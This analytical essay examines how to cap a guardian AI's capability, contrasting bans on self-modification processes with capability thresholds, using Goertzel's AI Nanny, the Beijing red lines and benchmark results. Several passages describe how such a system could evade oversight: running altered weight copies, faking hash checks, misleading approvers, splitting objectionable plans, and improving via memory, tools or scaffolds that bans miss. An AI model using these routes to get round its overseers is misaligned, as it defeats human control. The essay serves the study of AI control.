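# Capping an AI's Capability: Forbidding Processes or Forbidding Results

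## What a capability cap on a guardian AI is for

A capability cap is meant to keep an AI system from becoming more capable than its makers chose. Some proposals would put one on a guardian AI, a system that has the power to prevent catastrophes or to stop people from building dangerous rival AIs, but may not pursue open-ended goals. The cap can be a process ban, which forbids listed operations such as retraining the system, changing its code or having it build a successor, or a capability threshold, which forbids ability above a stated level, however the system gained it. The two are easy to confuse, and one early proposal for a guardian uses both without distinguishing them.

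### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) started from a worry about technology in general. He expected technical progress to let small groups do more and more damage with less money and less intelligence, while people grew less able to keep watch. He thought halting this progress was impractical, and he did not want it halted permanently. He wanted time to prepare for the Singularity, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

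The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would draw on worldwide surveillance systems, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its makers would give it explicit goals, and it would take whichever actions it calculated would best serve those goals.

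Some of those goals are tasks. The Nanny should help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing. It should stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from doing those tasks. Within 200 years (a number Goertzel calls "somewhat arbitrary"), it should cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Other goals restrict the Nanny, which should have strong inhibitions against modifying its preprogrammed goals, against rapidly modifying its general intelligence, and against doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand. It should stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. A year later, Goertzel (2012) wrote in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* that the Nanny might hold off the Singularity forever, or only until humanity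 better understands how to bring about a good one.

Goertzel capped the Nanny at somewhat above human intelligence because he thought nobody had any idea how to build the alternative, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", which would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence while keeping human-friendly goals. He considered preserving goals through radical self-modification a difficult philosophical and technical problem, and he saw a huge and probably irreducible uncertainty in creating anything massively more intelligent than oneself. He thought the Nanny was "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project that a serious effort might finish in a couple of decades.

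So the proposal depends heavily on the cap, because the cap is what makes the Nanny the easier project. Without it, the makers would have a self-improving superhuman system and would need the solution that Goertzel said nobody had.

### How strong the guardian has to be

A guardian AI has to be able to beat whatever it guards against. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel told them to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This is a fairly persuasive argument that the Nanny could do its job, but the analogy also places the Nanny's makers among the chimps. If the guardian sees through human projects as easily as a person sees through a chimp's, its makers are badly placed to inspect its reasoning or, if necessary, tell it that it has misread its goals.

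Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that people's objections to an action depend heavily on how someone presents it to them. A guardian could exploit that, or could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. Alexey Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects more bluntly that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and not easy to control. Turchin looks instead for the safest and simplest AI that could do the job, one less different from humans.

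Chalmers argues that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it needs everything the ordinary system needs plus whatever the nannying requires. By the time someone finishes a Nanny at level *n*, we can expect an ordinary system at level *n* + 1 to exist already, making the Nanny obsolete. An enormous coordinated project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible and notes that a single breakaway project could ruin it.

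A cap makes it harder for a guardian AI to stay ahead of its rivals. In his main argument for the Singularity, Chalmers stipulates that successive levels differ by at least some fixed positive amount δ. If this holds for the Nanny and its rivals, a guardian frozen at level *n* trails by at least δ once one rival generation passes it, and by at least *k*δ after *k* generations do. An uncapped guardian could try to catch up, but a capped one has to be ahead when it takes over and then keep every rival from overtaking it, unless its makers let the cap rise as rivals improve.

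The cap must therefore be high enough for the guardian to stop rivals and low enough for people to understand and correct it. Nothing in the proposal guarantees a comfortable range between those limits, and the phrase "somewhat above the human level" is too vague to locate one. Chalmers uses "AI+" for anything beyond human level and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He counts the Nanny as AI+, but there is a wide range of capability between a slightly superhuman machine and AI++.

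A cap also leaves some dangers where they were. Althaus's commenter jimrandomh liked the idea of a time-limited prohibition on self-modification and self-improvement, but only for a short stage of development and testing. Hand the capped system full control of the world, on this view, and most of the safety problems of an uncapped one come back. Its values could drift without any self-modification, because the world changes and so do the definitions through which the system interprets it. The handover is awkward too. The more intelligent successor that takes over within 200 years is itself a threatening technology, and someone has to research and prototype it while the guardian is suppressing threatening technologies. (Carl Shulman suggested in reply that the guardian would probably block only unauthorised or unsupervised work.)

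*Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they are right, the cap saves much less work than Goertzel hoped. A cap can't correct goals that were wrong from the start, but it could still matter, because a mistake in the goals of a system whose capability stays fixed is a different kind of mistake from one in a system that keeps getting stronger.

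### Two wordings in one essay

Goertzel states the limit on growth twice, in different words. His list of goals includes a strong inhibition against "rapidly modifying its general intelligence". Later, when asked why the Nanny would keep its original goals, he says it is programmed "not to radically modify itself".

The first wording restricts a result, so one would check compliance by measuring the guardian's general intelligence at two dates and comparing the measurements. The second restricts an operation, so one would look at what the guardian did to itself. The two wordings also serve different purposes. The first is meant to hold back the growth in intelligence. The second appears in a defence of the Nanny's goals, where Goertzel treats the system's inability to make itself dramatically smarter through judicious self-modification as a drawback that humanity accepts for the 200 years.

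Goertzel defines neither "rapidly" nor "radically", though the inhibition depends on both. "Rapidly" limits only speed. Suppose there were an agreed scale of general intelligence and the guardian's score rose by 2 per cent a year, which few people would call rapid. Over 200 years, the score would be multiplied by 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Goertzel plainly did not want that, but his wording doesn't rule it out, because "somewhat above the human level" describes the system when it is switched on, and the inhibition limits only how fast it changes after that.

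"Radically" has a different problem, which is that it could refer to the size of an edit or the size of its effects. Changing one number in a program, such as how many steps it plans ahead, is a tiny edit that might make the program far better, while rewriting thousands of lines to run on new hardware might leave its ability unchanged.

Readers have filled in these gaps differently. TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 summarise the Nanny as reluctant to "increase its intelligence". They omit "rapidly", which turns a limit on the speed of growth into a limit on any growth. The commenter jimrandomh describes freezing the AI's intelligence level by prohibiting self-modification and self-improvement. This combines a result with a method and assumes that the method achieves it.

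### What can change in an AI system

Whether it does depends on which parts of a system can change. Goertzel was thinking of designs with goals written out explicitly, but most current discussion concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, as when engineers show a model thousands of solved cases and make small changes to the numbers until its answers improve. Use means running the finished model, for example to summarise a report, and ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

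A model runs inside a scaffold, or harness, made up of prompts, tools, memory and control code. For example, a scaffold might let a model search the web and then make it check its answer before replying. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats changing the scaffold and changing the weights as two separate ways to improve, and an agent can use one without the other. The two can also be connected. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own further training, so the text it produces changes its weights.

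Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own weights, code or stored state, whether or not the system gets better. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives the example of a computer virus that disguises itself to evade detection software, which changes the virus without improving it. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system more capable, as when a program tunes its own settings to the computer it runs on and then solves problems it used to fail.

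Recursive self-improvement goes further, because each improvement also raises the capacity to make more of them. For example, an AI might design a better learning method for itself, then use that method to find a still better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design increasingly superior systems, and credits Yudkowsky with defining it in terms of the capacity to improve. Goertzel himself expects something like it. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a much later debate in which he argues for speeding up decentralised AI development, he describes a human-level system that revises its own source code, builds itself new hardware and progresses faster as a result.

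The definition covers more than one machine rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research system of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A ban on a guardian editing its own code would cover only part of such a loop.

### A guardian that keeps notes

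Suppose a guardian's job is to find hidden projects to build rival AIs. After each incident, it writes a note recording which signs came first, what it tried and what worked. It looks up the relevant notes before each new case, without anyone retraining it or changing its code.

Suppose a guardian AI's makers run a yearly drill with 100 staged projects. The guardian finds 60 in the first year and 90 five years later, after taking many notes. One version of the cap forbids it to retrain, change its code or build a successor. An inspector compares its weights and code with sealed copies from the first day, finds no difference and passes it. Another version forbids it to score above 80 on the drill, so the tester fails it.

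The verdicts can also be reversed. If a different guardian retrains itself to run on cheaper chips and its score stays at 60, it has broken the process ban but stayed within the threshold. This guardian isn't obviously the safer of the two, either. The first guardian's makers can read its notes if it writes them in plain language, but retraining may have changed the second guardian's goals in ways that no drill on hidden projects would reveal.

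One could patch the process ban by adding stored state to the list of things the guardian may not change. This would forbid note-keeping, arguably rightly, since notes are a self-modification and they did make the guardian more capable. But without notes, the guardian would not recognize a trick it had seen before, while the people it watches would remember what worked. One could instead patch the threshold by returning to Goertzel's phrase and limiting only *general* intelligence, so that the guardian could get better at its job. Someone would then have to decide whether skill at finding concealed projects is only skill at the job, since it might also help the guardian conceal things of its own.

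The notes can even become recursive. Let the guardian also record which of its notes proved useful and how best to organise them. Each year's notes now help it write better ones the next year, with the same weights and the same code as on day one. (How far a loop like that could go is another matter.)

The standard worry about process bans is that a system can improve through an operation nobody thought to list. Thresholds depend on tests, and the usual concern is that a test can miss an ability the system has.

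## Defining the cap by forbidden processes

To write a process ban, a guardian AI's makers have to specify which parts of the system to protect, which operations to forbid on each part, who may grant exceptions, and how an inspector will check whether the guardian has complied. The guardian may do anything the makers leave off the list, so most of the difficulty is in drafting the ban.

### Writing the list

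The table below shows what a fairly complete ban might look like for a guardian that runs on a neural network. Training code is the program that adjusts the weights, and the hardware allotment is the number of chips the guardian may use.

| Protected part | What the guardian may not do | Who may make an exception | How an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train or edit them after a fixed date | An outside board, for dangerous faults only | Compares the stored file with a sealed original |
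| Training code | Run it, or copy it to other machines | Nobody | Reads access logs and looks for unexplained computing |
| Scaffold | Change its own prompts, tools or control code | The makers, for security repairs | Compares the files and reads every difference |
| Memory | Keep any kind of record the makers haven't approved | The makers, for each new kind of record | Reads the records |
| Hardware allotment | Run on more than an agreed number of chips | An outside board, for a fixed number of days | Counts chips and meters electricity |

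The weights are the easiest part to protect, because a finished model can run without anyone changing them. Memory is much harder, because the guardian needs notes to do its job. The makers might let it store facts about open cases and make it delete them when a case closes. But a fact about cases, such as "the last three smugglers used this port", can also teach the guardian how to catch smugglers.

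A ban worded in terms of "code" can also miss changes to a program. In a programming language such as Prolog, a running program can add new rules to its own store of facts, which changes what it does without anyone editing the file that an inspector would look at. The makers also need to cover the software around the model. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to come from compounding gains across models, tools, agent orchestration, and the architectures that connect them.

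A ban with no exceptions would probably be a mistake. Over the 200 years that Goertzel imagined, people would find security holes in the guardian's software, and a guardian that criminals can break into is worse than one that its makers occasionally repair. But the guardian could get around the ban by misleading whoever grants exceptions. A single engineer could approve an urgent repair within the hour. A board with members from several countries would take longer but would be harder to mislead.

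### What a hash check shows

The best argument for a process ban is that an engineer can block a training run before it starts, whereas a tester can measure an ability only once the system has it. The makers can keep the weights on storage that the guardian can't write to, keep the training code off its machines, and log every attempt to reach either. Retraining a large model also occupies many chips for a long time, so an inspector may notice the electricity use before the run ends. Blocking the run also blocks dangerous skills the makers didn't think of, so they don't have to guess which ones retraining would produce.

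Checking whether a stored file has changed is easy and very reliable. A cryptographic hash function computes a short fingerprint from a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one bit almost certainly gives a completely different one. An inspector records the fingerprint of the weights on the first day, computes it again a year later and compares the two.

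There are 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, or about 10⁷⁷. Some files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. A forger who tried 10²⁴ altered files every second would need around 10⁵³ seconds to match the fingerprint by luck, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. So if the fingerprints match, the inspector can be practically certain that the stored file hasn't changed.

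That is a narrower conclusion than it sounds:

- The match concerns a file in storage, and the guardian could be running from an altered copy on another machine. To rule this out, the hardware has to hash whatever it loads and sign the result, and the inspector then has to trust the hardware.
- Two matching checks a month apart don't rule out a change that someone reversed in between.
- The inspector learns nothing about files outside the check, such as notes, new tools or a second AI.
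- A failed match doesn't reveal how much has changed. One altered digit and a complete retraining give equally unfamiliar fingerprints, and so does rounding the weights to save memory, which may leave the guardian's ability about the same.

The inspector also needs a computer that the guardian can't tamper with. A system that controls robots, factories and surveillance networks could perhaps make an ordinary computer display the expected 64 characters.

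A system can become more capable while its weights stay frozen, so even with a perfect check, the makers may have chosen the wrong thing to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. That concern applies to a ban on changing a file with a known fingerprint, which is a very concrete red line.

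### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

The makers might use a general term in the ban to avoid a long list. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels: modification, improvement and recursive improvement. How much the ban covers depends heavily on which of these the makers name.

The broadest process ban forbids all self-modification. It would stop the guardian from retraining itself, but also from compressing an old log, clearing a full disk or renaming a file. The makers would see a steady stream of harmless violations and might get used to allowing them without checking. The advantage is that an inspector only has to establish that something changed, not whether the change made the guardian more capable.

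A ban on self-improvement permits harmless changes, but it requires a definition of improvement. For a program with one task, Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster, with less memory or with fewer errors. He thinks this definition doesn't work for general-purpose systems, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. For example, an update that makes the guardian better at finding hidden laboratories but worse at translating Finnish is not clearly an improvement. Yampolskiy suggests approximating intelligence with IQ tests for machines. But an inspector who does that is measuring capability, so the process ban becomes a capability threshold set at the guardian's previous score.

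Small improvements also take many trials to detect. Suppose a chess program's new version wins 50.5 per cent of its games against the old one, with no draws. Over 10,000 games it should win about 5,050, which is 50 more than an even split. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50 games, so if the two programs were equally good, the new version would still win at least that many games about one time in six. The inspector needs 40,000 games for the expected excess to reach two standard deviations. Detection would be harder for most of a guardian's work, which would lack the clear winners and easy repetition of chess.

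The narrowest of the three bans covers only recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then optimizes its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster in the first round and 3 per cent faster in the second, then stop improving after a few more. An inspector who saw only the first round would have trouble distinguishing this from the start of open-ended self-improvement.

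The narrow ban also lets the guardian buy computers. Yampolskiy says that adding hardware doesn't count as recursive improvement, because the system isn't becoming better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster type of memory, not just buy more of the type it already has. This is a large gap for a guardian AI, because a system that can run a thousand copies of itself is considerably more powerful than one that can run ten.

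Alexey Turchin's classification shows how large the gap might be. He divides self-improvement into six levels: hardware, learning, rewriting code, changing goals, acquiring resources such as money, and running more AIs. Together they have around 30 sublevels. Turchin expects diminishing returns on each level but thinks that gains on different levels can multiply. If a system doubled its ability on each of the six, it would be 2⁶ = 64 times as capable, and a ban that blocked only code and goal changes would still allow a 16-fold gain. Turchin's own figures are guesses and far larger (100 to 1,000 times from extra hardware alone). But his conclusion that a system could reach a mild form of superintelligence by combining modest gains, without recursion, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

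Turchin also notes that definitions of self-improvement usually exclude learning, since most AI systems learn, but that learning in a neural network is much the same as changing the program. A ban that allows "learning" and forbids "self-modification" could therefore allow and forbid the same operation.

"Self" is no easier to define. Yampolskiy observes that after several rounds of recursive improvement, most of the original source code may be gone, leaving it unclear what the improved "self" is. He suggests viewing such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. On that view, a ban on self-improvement that doesn't mention successors leaves out the main case.

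A designer could also lock some parts of a system and let it modify the rest. Yampolskiy mentions "bounded autonomy", a term from Nivel and colleagues for a system that may not modify some of its own elements, and asks whether a self-improving system would need fixed portions such as its encoded goals. Locking those portions might help keep a guardian's goals stable, but it wouldn't cap the guardian's capability, because everything else could keep improving.

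### Known algorithms on a large computer

Yudkowsky's version of a process ban instead rules out extensive self-modification and algorithms that people don't understand. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to be decisive stays within these limits. Its advantage could come from size. The builders might run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computing cluster until it could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while people continuously watched its processes and the problems it was working on.

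The builders would give up whatever capability they could have gained through self-improvement. In return, according to Arbital, several safety problems would become much simpler. One is reflective stability, which concerns whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its goals and safeguards. Another is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal stated in human terms to the AI's own picture of the world. With a fixed design, the builders can concentrate on one representation of the world instead of having to make that connection survive every redesign. Limiting dangerous capabilities gets easier for a similar reason. A defender of the design adds in the comments that builders could monitor the AI's thoughts without first ensuring that its transparency would survive self-improvement.

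This ban allows the weights to change. The same defender concedes that one could describe a network in training as improving itself, but says training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. An inspector would therefore have to judge whether people still understand the system, which is harder than checking a hash of the weights. A commenter raises a borderline case, an agent that starts with one set of features for interpreting its data and gradually replaces them with better ones that it has found and trained itself on. It isn't self-modifying in the classic sense, but after enough replacements its builders might not understand it very well.

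Nobody knows whether such an AI could reach the needed capability first. Arbital says this depends on how much capability a system can gain by self-modification, and at what stage. If the gains are small until a system is very powerful, an organisation with an enormous cluster and perhaps better algorithms can do without them and still beat a medium-sized competitor. If the gains are large and come early, the competitor can make up for its smaller computers by letting its AI redesign itself. Holding the lead might then take more effort and coordination than anyone could reasonably manage. The entry gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, doesn't focus only on such designs.

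The reliance on a very large cluster also conflicts with the table's row on hardware. A guardian that can't improve its algorithms has to get its advantage from hardware, so a strict hardware allotment could take away its main advantage over rivals. The makers would have to start with a very generous allotment or let it rise as rivals buy more chips.

The defender accepts these drawbacks because they believe AI systems will be much better at designing AI than at keeping it under control. An example is Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent, while Lenat had to handle all the problems of control. Paul Christiano disputes this belief and sees no meaningful difference between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design. According to the entry, however, intending to build a non-self-improving AI isn't enough, since an AI that would prefer to think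 differently may find some other way to do so.

### The Beijing red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, produced the best-known public wording of a ban on AI self-improvement. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Under the first, an AI should not be "able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed the statement after a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024.

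This text mixes several kinds of limit. Copying is an operation, and an inspector can look for copies. Improvement is a result, so it has the measurement problem that Yampolskiy describes. "Similar or greater abilities" is a capability threshold inside a process ban, because an inspector who finds that a guardian has built another AI must still compare the two to decide whether the guardian has crossed the line. The words "able to", read strictly, mean that a system crosses the line if it could improve itself without permission, even if it never does. Developers could comply by keeping the system too unskilled to retrain itself or by denying it access to its weights and training code, and the statement doesn't specify which.

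The word "itself" also leaves a gap, because two AIs that each retrain the other don't literally improve themselves. The clause on new systems might not cover this case, since neither AI creates one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and Duan, 2025) closes the gap by restating the red line more broadly, to cover an AI's improvement of "itself or other AI systems".

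The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also calls for developers to demonstrate this to their domestic authorities. So a guardian's makers couldn't meet the burden just by pointing out that no inspector had caught the guardian improving itself.

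The weakest part of the wording is probably "human approval". Clymer and colleagues say that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless. They point to how AI companies already work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. By Anthropic's definition, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A person can do all of that without understanding the output. This arrangement arguably satisfies the Beijing wording even when the task is to build the next model, because a person approves the work and gives a little assistance.

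The volume makes this worse. A reviewer approving 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Comments are an imperfect proxy for attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to say, but the decline is consistent with reviewers paying less attention.

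The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. Together, they must show a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it. If they fail, they must stop developing that piece and halt any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases.

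This would make it considerably harder to approve changes without properly reviewing them. For a guardian AI, though, the audits have two weaknesses. First, the auditors take samples to find systematic failures, and if they examined one change in twenty at random, they would miss a single disastrous change 95 per cent of the time. The makers of a guardian could fix this by auditing every exception to the ban, if there were few enough. The second weakness is harder to fix. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the field doesn't understand deep learning well enough. A team could explain its data, code and procedure perfectly, pass the audit, and still not know what the retrained guardian would do.

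Another of the Beijing red lines gives the approvers some protection. Under it, no AI should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. But a guardian that wanted an upgrade might need to mislead the approvers only once.

### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path* (2024) drops the exception for human approval. ControlAI, in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign against superintelligence, presents it as groundwork for that campaign. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". Two AIs that retrain each other would clearly violate this. The purpose is to keep the feedback loop of AI development slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop someone from using AI to break through the other limits. (The plan also has a separate condition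 that limits general intelligence.)

Taken literally, the condition would forbid a programmer from letting an AI correct a typo in training code. The plan therefore forbids AIs only from playing a major role in improving AIs. An AI may fix typos and write trivial functions, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

One critic of the plan expects the boundary between major and minor roles to be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. His example is a function that tries many training settings and keeps the ones that work best. He would call it trivial, since programmers write such functions all the time, but its whole purpose is to improve a model. Speed blurs the boundary further. If an AI writes in a minute what a programmer could have written in a day, it has done nothing people couldn't do themselves, but a thousand such contributions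 might greatly accelerate the research. The critic adds that AI companies would have extraordinary incentives to push against the rule, because it restricts the research they exist to do.

In an online exchange with the plan's authors, a critic made a similar complaint, that the condition would be too unpopular to implement or too weak to matter. The authors replied that it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people as code. They said this made the condition much less burdensome, since it covered a very small subset of AI activities and excluded most innocuous software. The critic asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, whose weights come from gradient descent, the standard optimisation method for training neural networks. If so, he thought the condition was still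 fairly onerous.

The two sides seem to be counting different things, one all software and the other only AI. Most software is code that people wrote, so the definition does exempt a great many programs. But almost everything people now call AI has trained weights, and the critic is right that the definition exempts very little of it. The exempt programs are mainly ones like spreadsheets and web browsers, which few people would have expected a rule about AI to cover.

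The definition's advantage is that an inspector can apply it without testing a system's ability, since the developer's records should normally show whether the weights came from optimisation. But how a system was made is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code would be exempt if a person wrote it, however much it improved, while a small trained model that completes lines of code would be covered unless it qualified for the exception for trivial work.

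The definition doesn't narrow the ban for a guardian AI, because the guardian's weights would almost certainly come from training. The ban would therefore apply to any work it did on itself or on another AI, and someone would still have to decide which of that work was trivial.

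## How a system can improve with its weights frozen

A guardian AI can become more capable even if every hash check on its weights matches. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes such a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which the system can change. The paper compares W to a craftsman's hands and C to his workshop. A better workshop lets the same hands do more, though it doesn't make them more dexterous.

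The table below lists six routes to improvement and the clause of a process ban that would catch each one.

| Route | What changes | What stays fixed | Clause that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per question | How long the guardian works, or how many tries it makes | Weights, scaffold, notes | Hardware allotment, if the guardian needs extra chips |
| Better prompts | The instructions the model receives | Weights, tools, control code | Scaffold, if the prompts are stored files |
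| Added tools | The programs the model can run | Weights | Scaffold, if the guardian keeps the tools |
| Accumulated memory | Notes from earlier work | Weights, control code | Memory |
| Rewritten scaffold | The code that decides what the model reads, does and checks | Weights | Scaffold |
| Many copies | The number of copies and how they combine their answers | The weights of each copy | Hardware allotment, if the copies need extra chips |

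None of these routes changes the weights or runs the training code, so the clauses that are easiest to enforce catch none of them.

### Longer thinking and more copies

Extra computation is awkward to ban because the guardian can use it without altering any files. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games, give some idea of how much it can matter. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions they take with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the same harness. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at low effort.

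A hardware allotment may not hold this kind of gain down. The maximum-effort run cost about $26,000, the least of the six settings, while the low-effort run cost about $38,000, perhaps because a player that thinks harder wastes fewer moves. A limit on total spending could therefore have allowed the strongest setting and blocked the weaker ones. The makers could limit computation per question instead, but they would have to define a question, and a guardian could split one hard question into ten easier ones.

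A system can also use computation to revise its answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition, calls the refinement loop that year's defining theme. In such a loop, a program proposes a solution to one task, gets feedback, revises the solution and repeats. Some of these loops are ordinary software wrapped around commercial AI systems.

Running many copies helps most when someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose each copy of the guardian has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. If 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If nobody can check the answers and the copies take a majority vote, at least 11 must be right, which would happen less than once in a million trials.

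In practice, copies of one model don't fail independently. *Audit the Scaffold* reports an experiment in which 30 agents from one model family attempted the same 55 programming tasks. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and at least one task was solved by none of them. The paper also proves that picking the best of several agents' answers can match the best agent's ceiling but can't exceed it. A guardian with many copies can still watch more places at once.

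### Prompts and memory

A clause on the scaffold covers a guardian that edits its stored prompts, but not one that writes itself a plan at the start of each case and then follows it. The plan guides the guardian as a prompt would, but it disappears when the case ends, and no stored file has changed.

Astra's results also show how much a model can gain from keeping its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, and 54.8 and 99.9 per cent at high effort.

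ARC Prize changed two features at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of a guardian's work. But both harnesses used the same model, so an inspector who hashed its weights would have had no reason to expect different scores.

The memory in that test lasted for only one game. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested memory that lasts from one task to the next. Its agents served customers of a simulated bank and had to find the bank's rules in a collection of about 700 documents. Each agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After an attempt, it learned whether it had succeeded, then wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid and saved it in a searchable store. A control agent could search the bank's documents but saved no rules.

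Two models succeeded more often with notes, although their weights did not change. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without notes and 10.3 per cent with notes based only on whether it had succeeded. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, it reached 17.0 per cent. The same corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Sonnet solved 26 tasks on its first pass, about as many as the control, and 48 on its fourth.

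These numbers warrant caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system and ran each condition only once. The agents also met the same tasks repeatedly, so the experiment is evidence that they can learn to handle recurring problems, but it didn't test them on new kinds of problem. Even on the repeated tasks, they forgot or misapplied some lessons. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next pass only 65 per cent of the time.

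The notes also helped other models. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent by reading Sonnet's notes, considerably better than with its own. A clause on memory therefore has to cover the notes a guardian receives as well as those it writes.

Learning over a series of different assignments seems to be harder. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with the weights frozen, on 120 tasks. Each task has five work assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best combination, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. When agents got feedback after a failure and could submit again, the median gain was 5.3 percentage points, some of which may have come from the second try alone.

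Under the exam's definition, keeping a better procedure for learning can count as recursive self-improvement, but remembering more facts does not. A guardian that takes notes on its own notes might therefore qualify.

### Tools and rewritten scaffolds

A system that writes programs can give itself abilities that its model lacks. For example, a model that plays chess badly might still write a program that searches millions of positions, and then follow the program's advice. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote a navigation program for a maze game and then added programs for combat and for modelling moving patrols. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a programming agent called Live-SWE-Agent that changes its own tools while it works. (A tool can also be another AI, which raises further problems.)

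*Audit the Scaffold* makes the stronger claim that rewriting C can widen the set of changes a system can make, as well as help it find them sooner. The paper's example is a programming agent stuck on a test that sometimes fails for no good reason. The agent writes a script to isolate the test and keeps the script, which lets it check repairs it previously couldn't verify.

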